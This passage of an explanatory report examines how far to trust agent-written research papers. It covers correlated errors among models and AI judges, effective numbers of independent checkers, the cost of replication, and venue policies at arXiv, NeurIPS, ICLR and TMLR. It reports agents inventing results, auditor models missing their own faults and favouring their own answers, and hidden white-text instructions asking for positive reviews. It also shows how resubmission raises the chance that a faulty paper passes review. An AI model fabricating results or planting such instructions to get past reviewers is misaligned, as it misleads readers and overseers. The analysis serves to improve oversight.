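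The 46% is a starting estimate, made before the platform learns more about the researcher or the paper. A clean audit history or a successful independent rerun should raise it. A platform can also use the group rate only to decide how often to audit, and reject papers only for their own faults. Newcomers are still at a disadvantage because they have no audit history, unless they can request a stronger check.

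Some group comparisons are wrong because the check makes more mistakes on one group than on another. Rock-Torcivia describes a study in which detectors of AI-written text misclassified over half of the samples by non-native English writers. Suppose an integrity check wrongly flags 20% of one group's sound records instead of the usual 10%. If it flags 45% of all that group's records, the usual correction gives a base rate of 50%, but the true rate is 42%. The platform would then audit these submitters more often because of the check's errors. To prevent this, it has to measure the check's error rates separately for each group.

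### Reliability scores for parts of a record

Trust can also vary within a single record. *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of different kinds of information taken from papers about perovskite solar cells, a type of thin-film cell. The system turned 10,258 papers into records, each with 97 fields describing the paper's best device, including the order of its layers, how it was made and how efficiently it converts light.

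One language model filled in the records' fields, and two judge models checked them. The judges' verdicts were averaged into an accuracy score for each of seven categories of field, and these scores accompany the records. Bibliographic data, cell definitions, fabrication steps and electrical measurements scored close to the maximum. Layer stacks and material synthesis scored lower. Stability tests scored lowest, because papers often give the test conditions only in a figure or a supplementary file.

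Software that uses the records can exclude categories below a chosen threshold. Yao and colleagues left the stability fields out of both of their analyses. In an illustrative design session, a team of agents drafts claims about solar cells, and a critic agent removes a clause that relies on an unreliable category.

The scores depend on the judges, so Yao and colleagues first compared three models with experts who had annotated 150 papers. Given written rules for deciding whether two values are equivalent, the models disagreed with the experts on only a few decisions per thousand. In a further test on ten smaller models, the rules mostly stopped the models from rejecting correct values that used different words or units, but did not help models that accepted wrong values.

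An accuracy score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Many papers do not report every property, so an empty field is often the right answer. A completely empty record scored 36.4% on the experts' test papers.

A category's score also doesn't give the reliability of an individual value. If nine fields are right 95% of the time and a tenth only 45% of the time, the category scores 90%, double the tenth field's accuracy. One of the judges was the model that had filled in the records, so it may have favored its own answers. Yao and colleagues recommend auditing new samples as people reuse the database.

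The scores measure only whether a record matches the paper. If a paper exaggerates a cell's efficiency and the system copies the figure correctly, the field counts as accurate. To know how far to trust the efficiency itself, a reader would also need an error rate for the papers.

The same approach could suit agent-written papers, whose parts also differ in reliability. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, checks that the code matched the paper failed far more often than checks that the baselines were honest. A platform could attach one rate to a paper's description of its method and another to its baseline results, but it would have to measure both again for each new model.

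### When a stronger check is worth its cost

A stronger check, such as a replication, is worth paying for if it prevents more harm on average than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that a record is faulty after any earlier checks, *s* the sensitivity of the stronger check, *H* the harm if someone acts on a faulty record, and *C* the cost of the check. The check prevents p × s × H of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when:

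p > C / (s × H)

Suppose a funder will lose $50,000 on a field trial if the leaf study's result is false. A small replication costs $6,000 and would catch 90% of false results, so it is worth paying for if the chance of a false result is above 6,000/(0.9 × 50,000), or about 13%. The earlier calculations gave an 18% chance that a passed record is faulty when the base rate is 50%, so the funder should pay for the replication in that case. With a base rate of 5%, the chance is 1.2%, and the funder should skip it.

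This simple rule leaves out two things. The stronger check can wrongly reject a sound result, and the funder might decide against the trial even without a check. Let *B* be the benefit of a trial based on a sound result, and *f* the false-positive rate of the stronger check. If the funder would otherwise run the trial, the average gain from the check, before its cost, is:

p × s × H − (1 − p) × f × B

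If the funder would otherwise cancel the trial, the check can only help by rescuing sound results, and it may let some false ones through. The average gain is then:

(1 − p)(1 − f) × B − p × (1 − s) × H

With a benefit of $20,000 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the replication has these values:

| Base rate | Chance that the passed result is false | Best choice without the replication | Average gain from the replication, before its cost |
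|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | Run the trial | −$500 |
| 50% | 18% | Run the trial | $7,400 |
| 84% | 54% | Cancel the trial | $6,100 |

A $6,000 replication is clearly worthwhile only in the middle row. In the top row, canceling the trial whenever the replication failed would do more harm than good even if the replication were free. In the bottom row, the funder would avoid most of the harm by canceling the trial, so the replication barely pays for itself.

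Cheap checks are worth running even when a record is much less likely to be faulty. The automated reproductions in Kohler and colleagues' study cost at most $7.54 each where the software reported a cost. If such a check caught half of the faulty records and each faulty record caused $500 of harm, the check would be worth running under the simple rule on any record with more than a 3% chance of being faulty. This excludes the cost of paying someone to investigate flagged records, which could easily exceed the cost of the computation.

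The harm is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. A false result does almost no harm in a preprint that nobody reads, but much more once other agents use it as a baseline. A platform could therefore repeat the calculation when people start to cite or reuse a record. It should also keep auditing some records at random, even when the rule does not require a check, because its estimates of *p* will otherwise go out of date.

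## When records and checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose ten laboratories each ask an agent whether the new training method improves the leaf program, and all ten agents report that it does. If the agents all run on the same language model, they may all have made the same error, such as dividing the photographs at random so that the same leaves appear in the training and test sets. A reader who counts the ten records as ten independent confirmations will then be too confident.

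A checker can also share an error with a record's author. An auditor model built on the same language model may read the script and classify the random division as normal. Even a single record then passes when it should fail. Suppose a check wrongly flags 10% of sound records and catches 80% of faults in general, but only 50% of the faults that its own model tends to make. For records written by that model, a pass then multiplies the odds that the record is sound by 1.8 instead of 4.5.

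Error correlation is the degree to which two producers or checkers make errors on the same items. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together.

### Where shared errors come from

Ten leaf studies could go wrong together for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Shared element | How the leaf studies could go wrong together | What would break the link |
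|---|---|---|
| Training data | Different models learned from the same tutorials, which divide pictures at random | A check by fixed code or by a specialist |
| Base model | Agents with different names run on one model and choose the same unsuitable setting | A model from another developer |
| Agent software | The software always picks the version with the best test score | Other software around the same model |
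| Dataset | All ten studies use the same mislabeled photographs | New photographs |
| Prompt | Every laboratory asks its agent to show that the new method works | A neutral instruction |

Some of these causes have appeared in experiments. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on a list, and it could do the same in every study it runs. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some agents recalled the published findings about a well-known dataset from their training data instead of analyzing the dataset. Ten such agents would agree with one another and with the original paper without adding any evidence.

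The causes of shared mistakes are hard to separate in practice because two agents from one company often share a model, software and training data.

### How many independent records ten records are worth

Suppose *n* records estimate the same quantity, such as the improvement in accuracy. Each estimate's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*.

1. The variance of the sum of the errors is the *n* separate variances plus a shared part for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs: nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ².
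2. The average is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²: σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
3. The average of *k* independent estimates would have variance σ²/k. The two are equal when k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This *k* is the effective number of independent estimates:

| Correlation | Ten records count as | One hundred records count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
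| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If the correlation between records is r, their effective number can't exceed 1/r, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.2, a million records would count as fewer than five independent ones.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits the formula to Kish (1965) and notes that it describes the variance of an average only if all the errors have the same variance. If one of the ten leaf studies used a hundred times as many photographs as the others, a plain average would waste that study's extra precision, and the formula would be a poor guide to the average's variance.

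### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Measuring *r* for whole research records would take many records with known faults, so most of the evidence comes from simpler tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models on another set of 14,042. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the first set and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 13% on the first set and 33% on the second.

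Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points on the first set. After Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors, pairs of more accurate models still shared more of their errors.

Models may also make the same mistakes for reasons other than shared training. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models will choose them more often than they would by chance. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will seem to share an error. Questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models, which could partly explain why these models look so similar. Most of the models studied date from 2024 or earlier.

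In the same study, judge models that compared other models' answers with their own overrated weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had made the same mistake. For some judges, this effect was especially large with models from their own company. Judges also underrated stronger models, whose correct answers they marked as wrong. An auditor with access to code and logs doesn't have to rely only on its own answer, so the effect may be smaller in an audit.

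Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, according to Kim and colleagues' summary. Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are right. They found, too, that model judges favor models similar to themselves. Models from different companies can be similar, so a judge from another company is not necessarily impartial.

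### The forecasting figure of 0.77

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher number. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Across the three pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised this only to 0.78. For people, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from Mannes et al. (2014).

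The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference. When an event surprises everyone, all forecasters have a large error in the same direction, even if they think independently. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each say 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors, measured against the outcomes, will have a correlation of 0.86. The human figures would be comparable only if they came from the same questions and used the same definition of error.

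Surprising events are not the whole explanation, because all three models also overestimated how often events would happen. Their average squared errors were about twice that of the human community on the forecasting site that supplied the questions (0.16–0.18 against 0.084), so many of the errors were avoidable. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and forecasting an election is different from running an experiment, so the 0.77 is better treated as a pessimistic case than as an estimate for research records.

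### Results for newer models and for panels of judges

Newer models still share errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) studied 15 models available in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy questions and 0.38 on harder ones. By the formula, 15 such models are equivalent to 2.0 independent models on the easier questions and 2.4 on the harder ones.

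Panels of model judges give similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same 1,000 items, *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online products, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten open-weight models that compared pairs of answers:

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
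|---|---|---|
| 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 10 judges | about 0.2, implied by the effective number | 3.5 |

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The panel of 21 was more accurate than any of its members. But a panel's majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the weaker models could outvote the strongest one.

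Evidence from the most recent models is scarce but somewhat more encouraging. In *NIBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra analyzed brain-imaging data to judge whether the evidence supported a series of claims. Both were right 73.1% of the time, but they tended to make different errors. On one research question, access to the data changed Claude's usual answer from wrong to right on one claim and from right to wrong on three, while GPT-6 Astra improved on seven claims and got worse on none. The comparison covers only three research questions, so it can't establish how correlated the two models' errors are in general.

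### Many agents with one dataset

Agents that share a model and work from the same data often reach different results. Bertran and colleagues gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to them. The 4,946 runs covered three datasets and four models from 2025, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. An auditor model rejected a third of the runs as invalid. Among the rest, estimates of how television news affects political views still ranged from negative to positive.

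Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, and others encouraged the agent to try analyses until one supported it. With the second kind of prompt, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset. The auditor's screening reduced this gap but did not eliminate it. Laboratories that all prompt their agents to find support would therefore produce correlated errors even if they used different models.

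The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models under test. With neutral prompts, it rejected 5% of its own runs and 19–29% of the other models' runs. Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, or it may have failed to notice the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The study used only one auditor, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The results of many runs may also depend on only a few choices of method. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about the quality of a financial market on the same trading data. One choice of method could explain nearly all the variation in the results for a hypothesis, and agents that made the same choice differed little. If 100 agents choose one measure and 50 choose another, a reader has roughly two answers, not 150. In the study, review by other AI agents hardly reduced the variation.

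Comparing only the listed choices can miss one that changes a conclusion. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analysis decisions recovered in Bertran and colleagues' study did not fit the prepared categories, and that one of these decisions changed a conclusion.

Repeated runs of one model can also differ. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one analysis and got different output even from runs with identical settings, though the models could not run their code and correct it. But agents may vary less than people do. In the comparison with 73 human teams on immigration and social policy, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* found that Claude Code's estimates varied less than the human teams' for housing, health and a combined scale. A reader who took the agents' spread as the full uncertainty would be overconfident about those outcomes.

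Even a wide range of analyses covers only part of the uncertainty if they all use the same sample, because they share that sample's random error. An agent can overlook this. In one of the errors in *NIBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 called a claim supported because 94% of its own variants of the analysis were statistically significant, even though all the variants reused the same participants and its own estimate of the sampling uncertainty included zero.

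### When every checker misses the same fault

The effective number applies to averages. A platform that uses several checkers to find faults needs a different quantity, the share of faults that all of them miss.

Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of faulty records. If their misses are independent, all three miss a record with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If some faults are harder to find than others, each miss makes the next one more likely. The beta-binomial model describes this by giving every fault its own chance of being missed, drawn from a beta distribution. With a miss rate *m* and a correlation *r* between checkers, the chance that the next checker misses a fault that *k* others have already missed is:

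(m(1 − r) + kr) / (1 − r + kr)

For a miss rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5:

1. The first checker misses the fault with probability 0.20.
2. The second misses it, if the first did, with probability (0.1 + 0.5)/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.60.
3. The third misses it, if both others did, with probability (0.1 + 1)/(0.5 + 1), or 0.73.
4. All three miss it with probability 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.73, or 8.8%.

The correlation makes a joint miss eleven times as likely. Of 1,000 faulty records, about 88 would get past all three checkers instead of 8.

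The 8.8% figure depends on the statistical model as well as the correlation. With the same miss rates and the same correlation between every pair, the share of faults that all three checkers miss could be anywhere from 4% to 12%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models all fail together.

Joint failures can also be more common than expected from the pairwise correlations. All 67 models in Chen's larger test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0–8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

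The form of the question matters too. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice answers, at least one model got every question right. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the 79. An open-ended audit is closer to the second format, since the auditor has no list of possible faults to choose from.

### Why eight readings found half as many faults as expected

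The same reasoning applies when one auditor reads a record several times. In Dong's study of faulty Python programs, one reading caught 10.7% of them. If every program had the same chance of detection and the readings were independent, eight readings would catch 1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸, or about 60%. In the study, eight readings caught 30.0%.

Some faults being harder to notice than others can be enough to produce the gap, even if the readings don't influence one another or repeat the same random slips. For example, if the auditor has a 34.5% chance of noticing each of the easier 31% of faults in any one reading, and no chance of noticing the rest, then one reading catches 10.7% of all faults and eight catch 30%. This calculation assumes that the readings of any given program are independent.

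*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random error from shared error on a different task, rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. One model's repeated answers to the same question had almost unrelated errors once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on that question (correlations of −0.01 to 0.03). Two different models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or at 0.60–0.69 by measures that give less weight to extreme values. Asking again removes the random error, but the shared error remains even after switching models. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the shared error, and the study does not identify its cause.

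In Dong's study, adding other models found more faults. Twenty pooled readings from three models missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs, while 40 readings from six models missed 32. Two model raters again attributed 25 of those 32 misses to unclear instructions. More auditors cannot reliably find a fault if nobody has defined what correct work looks like.

### Identical errors in different papers

A rare mistake shared by many papers can also be useful, because it suggests that they have a common source. Rock-Torcivia reports that James Heathers, one of the developers of the GRIM test, found the same few errors in about 200 papers on patient data. They included "Kolmogorovor", a misspelling of the mathematician Kolmogorov's name, and the phrase "5 mL gel-containing biochemistry tubes". Heathers suspects that the papers are variants of one paper that a paper mill sold many times.

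An identical error is stronger evidence of a connection when people are unlikely to make it independently. Many researchers divide photographs at random without help from a language model, so two leaf studies with that fault need not be related. Two authors are very unlikely to invent "Kolmogorovor" independently, though one could have copied it from the other.

Some language models leave a similar pattern when they invent people, reusing the same names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models for fictional experts and counted the names. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of its answers, often with "Marcus Chen" when the prompt asked for a pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93%. These habits changed between versions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 using "Elena Vasquez" in only 6% of answers.

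They then searched Zenodo, a research repository, for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 records attributed to them. The records were dated 2020 to 2023, but 99% had entered the registry of identifiers in March and April 2026. "Elena Vasquez" was the most frequent author, although nobody had searched for that name.

The name appears on only 77 of the records, so a search for it would have missed the others, which were linked by the false journals and the registration dates. Real people also have these names, so a name alone is no reason to accuse an author. The method may also soon stop working. Brzozowski told Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, that other models may pick up the names as text containing them spreads across the web and into training data. A provenance record that includes the model version would be more reliable, provided its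 author did not falsify it.

### Choosing checkers that fail differently

The simplest rule for a platform is to use checkers from different developers. This seems to help, but by varying amounts. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. For 17 models that interpret images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Chen found a difference of only 0.02 on the harder questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* predicted that judges from the same family would share more errors, but family did not generally explain the overlap, although it did on one dataset.

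A different kind of check is probably more effective than another brand of model. In Dong's study of reported results, the auditor model caught most of the invented values that the fixed program missed, because it used different information. For the leaf study, a script that looks for the same leaf in the training and test sets would not rely on a language model to judge what is normal.

Checkers that fail differently also raise different false alarms. Suppose three checkers each wrongly flag 10% of sound records and one flag is enough to hold a record back. If their false alarms are independent, the platform will hold back 27% of sound records. If the false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, that figure falls to 17% under a beta-binomial model. In Dong's pooled readings, going from eight readings by one model to 20 by three raised sensitivity from 30.0% to 48.2%, but it also raised the false-positive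 rate from 16.0% to 36.0%. Sensitivity rose by about 0.9 points for each additional point of false positives, compared with 1.7 when the first model read again.

Adding a weak checker for variety can make a majority vote worse. Across all 455 groups of three that Chen formed from the 15 models, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on the harder questions. But when the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. A platform should therefore look first for checkers of similar quality, then for low correlation among them.

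### Measuring the overlap with known faults

A platform can measure how its checkers overlap by giving all of them the same records with known faults. Suppose two checkers read 200 faulty records. Each misses 40, and 24 of those are the same records. Independent checkers would both miss about 8. The correlation is:

(0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

With three or more checkers, the platform should also count the faults that all of them miss, because that number can't be calculated from the pairwise figures. A precise estimate needs a large test. If the three checkers all missed the faults in 18 of the 200 records (9%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 14%. Running automated checkers on 200 records may take little effort, but building the records and confirming their faults takes people's time.

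Planted faults may give a falsely reassuring result. If they are easier to find than natural ones, few checkers will miss them and the test will show little overlap. The platform should therefore include faults that people found in real records, and keep the results for each kind of fault separate. It should also run a separate test for each model that writes records, because a checker that is good at finding other models' faults can still be bad at finding its own. The results hold only for a limited time, since an update to either the writing model or the checking model can change the overlap.

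### Discounting agreement in a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Suppose ten agent-written leaf studies find an average improvement of 0.02, and each study has a standard error of 0.015. The combined uncertainty depends on the correlation between their errors:

| Correlation | Effective number of studies | Standard error of the average | 95% confidence interval |
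|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.011 to 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.008 | 0.004 to 0.036 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 0.013 | −0.006 to 0.046 |

With the highest correlation, ten studies that agree on average are still compatible with no improvement. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a similar problem in real data on model judges, where treating every vote as independent could change the result of a statistical test. Its remedy was to treat each pair of answers as one observation, however many judges had voted on it. A meta-analysis could likewise treat all studies of one dataset as a single source, or report separate averages for each model version and dataset.

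Nobody has measured the correlation for most research questions, and the figures for quiz answers or forecasts are not valid substitutes. An analyst who picks a high value can dismiss almost any body of evidence. It is more honest to show the result for several values, as the table does, and to say where the conclusion changes. In this example, the interval reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.4.

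A wider interval also does not correct a shared bias. If all ten studies tested their models on the same leaves used for training, their average may be far too high, and an eleventh study that kept the training and test leaves separate would be more informative than a hundred more with the same flaw.

### Re-checking every record from a model version

When an auditor finds a fault in one record, error correlation gives a reason to look for it in others from the same source. Suppose a proportion *m* of records has a particular fault, and the correlation between records from one model version is *r*. Once one of them turns out to be faulty, the chance that another has the same fault rises from *m* to:

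m + r(1 − m)

For a fault that affects 1% of records, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance from 1% to 10.9%. If a targeted check costs $0.50 per record and finds every case, the cost of finding a faulty record falls from $50 to about $4.60. Checking all 10,000 records from that version would cost $5,000. A targeted check can be this cheap because it looks for one known fault, such as a faulty line in the script that divides the photographs.

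Repeated runs of one model often differ, so a fault in one record may be an isolated slip. The platform can start by checking 50 records chosen at random from the same version. If none of them has the fault, it probably affects fewer than 6% of that version's records, and the platform can decide whether the harm justifies checking more.

The fault may also come from something other than the model, such as the agent software. In that case, records from other models that use the same software will have it too, while records from the same model in other software may not. The batch should therefore consist of the records that share the likely cause. Identifying them requires provenance data that names the software, dataset and prompt as well as the model version.

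Belonging to the batch is not enough reason to withdraw a paper, because with a 10.9% chance of a fault, almost nine in ten of the records would not have it. If the targeted check caught only 80% of the faulty records and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, about half of its flags would be false alarms, so someone would have to confirm each flag before the platform acted on it.

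## How publication platforms decide what to accept

Few platforms collect the files they would need to audit papers at random or re-check every paper from one model version. Four venues illustrate what platforms do instead as of late 2026: the preprint server arXiv, the large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Their recent rules mostly concern disclosure of AI use, invented references and the number of papers an author may submit. None of the four appears to re-run experiments as a condition of acceptance.

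### Disclosure, references and code

arXiv requires authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and does not let them list it as an author. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. For 2027, ICLR also requires a section on AI use in every paper and treats a substantial falsehood written by a model as an ethics violation by the authors.

Readers can learn from a disclosure that a model was involved, but not whether the results are right. Many authors don't disclose their use of models at all. HKUST Library cites a 2025 report in which up to 22% of computer-science papers showed signs of language-model use, while only 1% of 200 randomly chosen papers disclosed any.

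In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, gave examples that include invented references and a leftover instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers, according to 404 Media. The ban can punish someone who leaves such an instruction in a table, but an agent that fills the table with invented values leaves no such evidence. Authors may still use AI for drafting and analysis, according to The Next Web.

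Dietterich said that after their bans ended, authors would have to get their papers through peer review before posting them. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that only some authors will face this requirement, typically for three papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints, and it holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed.

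Research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that the platform could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). One of them noted that arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly, not to check its quality (Inside Higher Ed, *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”*, 2026).

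Some venues screen for machine-written text. NeurIPS 2026 required position papers, which argue for a point of view, to be substantially written by people. After running a detector on the submissions, NeurIPS decided to reject 178 (18.4%) without review and to request evidence of human involvement for another 123. The result depended heavily on the detector's settings. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, analyzing the text in medium-sized passages cut the share of papers with AI scores of 90–100% from 42.7% to 12.7%. These scores do not measure whether an experiment took place.

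Rules about code are weaker. TMLR lets authors upload code with the final version of a paper, which is too late to help reviewers. At ICLR, reviewers don't have to read appendices, where authors often put the details that a checker would compare with the code. Authors may not share their data and code even when a journal requires it. *Agentic Publication Protocol* (Lu and Qi, 2026) cites a study of papers in *Science*, which had such a requirement. The researchers obtained the data and code for 44% of the papers and could reproduce the main findings of only 26%.

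TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* come closest to the right standard. They require accurate and convincing evidence for every claim and do not require novelty, so authors have less reason to exaggerate. Since July, each submission has also received an AI-written review of its soundness. The review makes no recommendation, and a human editor decides whether to accept the paper.

### Limits on submissions

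Both TMLR and ICLR now ration reviewers' time. 机器之心 reports that TMLR's submissions tripled in a year and its single-author submissions rose thirteenfold. An author may submit two papers a year if all are single-author, or nine if all have nine authors. Active reviewers may submit twice as many.

ICLR allows 20 submissions per author in 2027, but only one if none of the paper's authors qualifies as a reviewer. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified author. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. The limit saves reviewing time but restricts newcomers with good papers, some of which ICLR accepted in 2026. Newcomers may try to get around it by listing a qualified researcher who did none of the work as an author.

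Agents4Science, a conference first held in October 2025, required AI systems as authors and reviewers. It accepted Trehan and Chopra's paper. Several models reviewed each submission, and people reviewed the highest-ranked ones. But reviewers, whether models or people, cannot trace a paper's numbers if they see only the paper.

### What screening has missed and caught

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked the references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports at least 100 fabricated citations in 51 papers, or about one in 95 of those checked. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper.

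GPTZero's program searched the web and academic databases for each citation, and an employee confirmed every one it flagged, according to Fortune (2026). This check reduces false alarms but doesn't measure how many fabrications the program missed. GPTZero claims an accuracy above 99%, but that figure combines false alarms and missed fabrications. The company was also using the analysis to advertise its product.

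GPTZero's rate is not comparable with the one in 277 that Topaz and colleagues found in biomedical papers from early 2026, because they counted only references to articles that do not exist. GPTZero also counted a citation that gave a real title with the invented authors "John Doe and Jane Smith". NeurIPS suggested that some authors may have asked a model to format an incomplete reference. Nobody has checked whether the 51 papers also contain invented results.

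GPTZero's chief executive told Fortune that the company had earlier found 50 fabricated citations in papers under review at ICLR, which then hired it to check future submissions. Reviewers' use of AI may be part of the problem. A detector labeled 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). A similar test labeled nearly all of the reviews from 2022 as human-written, so false alarms probably don't explain the result.

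*AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革*, a Japanese summary from HeadTopics, describes two trial submissions to the journal *IEEE Access* in which screening caught weak papers. For the first, the experimenters used more than 20 prompts to have chatbots write a paper section by section. The journal rejected it after an automated check found fabricated references. For the second, an agent system called FARS planned a study of light pulses, ran the experiments and wrote the paper within a day. The journal objected that most of the paper's references were preprints, and the figures contained random dots and meaningless labels.

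Both decisions may have been right, but the reported objections concern the references and presentation. An agent could fix the references and redraw the figures without making its results more reliable. The rule against preprints could also count against sound papers in fields where researchers publish mainly on arXiv. Two rejections don't show how often such papers are accepted.

A TMLR editor tried questioning people instead. In August 2026, Nihar Shah picked ten papers that TMLR was about to reject without review and asked to talk to their authors. He met the authors of seven:

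| How the authors answered | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered every question | 1 |
| Explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions, such as where the paper supported a claim in its abstract | 3 |

Shah found a major error in the paper whose author had answered every question, and the author agreed. An author can therefore understand a paper that is wrong, though this one could correct the error. Shah chose papers that were already facing rejection, so the results do not describe TMLR's authors in general.

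He spent 20–25 hours on the interviews for the eight papers he read. He and his colleagues have since tested an automated exam on 31 researchers, who answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. The exam usually distinguished the two cases, but its lowest error rate was about 20%. Some participants also worried that it would disadvantage disabled researchers and non-native English speakers.

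### Three designs for agent-written papers

Other researchers have designed platforms or formats specifically for agents:

| Design | Built | Tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiXiv | A development version with review agents | Comparing papers, detecting hidden instructions, revising after review, voting | A large community of agents and people |
| Traxia | Parts of a prototype, including identities and a scoring formula | No results reported | Staking and markets for predicting results |
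| Agentic Publication Protocol | A file format and tools for preparing papers | Answers to questions about 11 papers | Agents that represent papers and start collaborations |

*aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that bases trust on repeated review. An agent submits a proposal or paper, language models criticize it with the help of a literature search, and the agent revises and resubmits it. The platform publishes the work if at least three of five models vote to accept it, and people can then comment on it.

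aiXiv also looks for hidden instructions to its reviewers, such as white text on a white page that asks for a positive review. It extracts font sizes and colors along with the words, scans them for suspicious patterns and has a language model examine anything it flags.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their system could tell accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones. They left out papers with average ratings between 5 and 6, which were the hardest to classify. The test measured agreement with conference reviewers, who usually don't check logs. No step in aiXiv's published workflow runs the code.

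Repeated review can also give a faulty paper more chances. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of accepting a paper with an invented result:

1. If the models err independently, the chance that at least three accept it is about 16%.
2. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance is 30%.
3. If the agent submits the paper five times, changing only the wording, and every vote is independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵, or about 59%.

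Revisions can also remove real faults, so the outcome depends on whether reviewers identify those faults or only object to the writing. A platform could reduce the risk by keeping earlier reviews attached to the paper and requiring a response to each objection.

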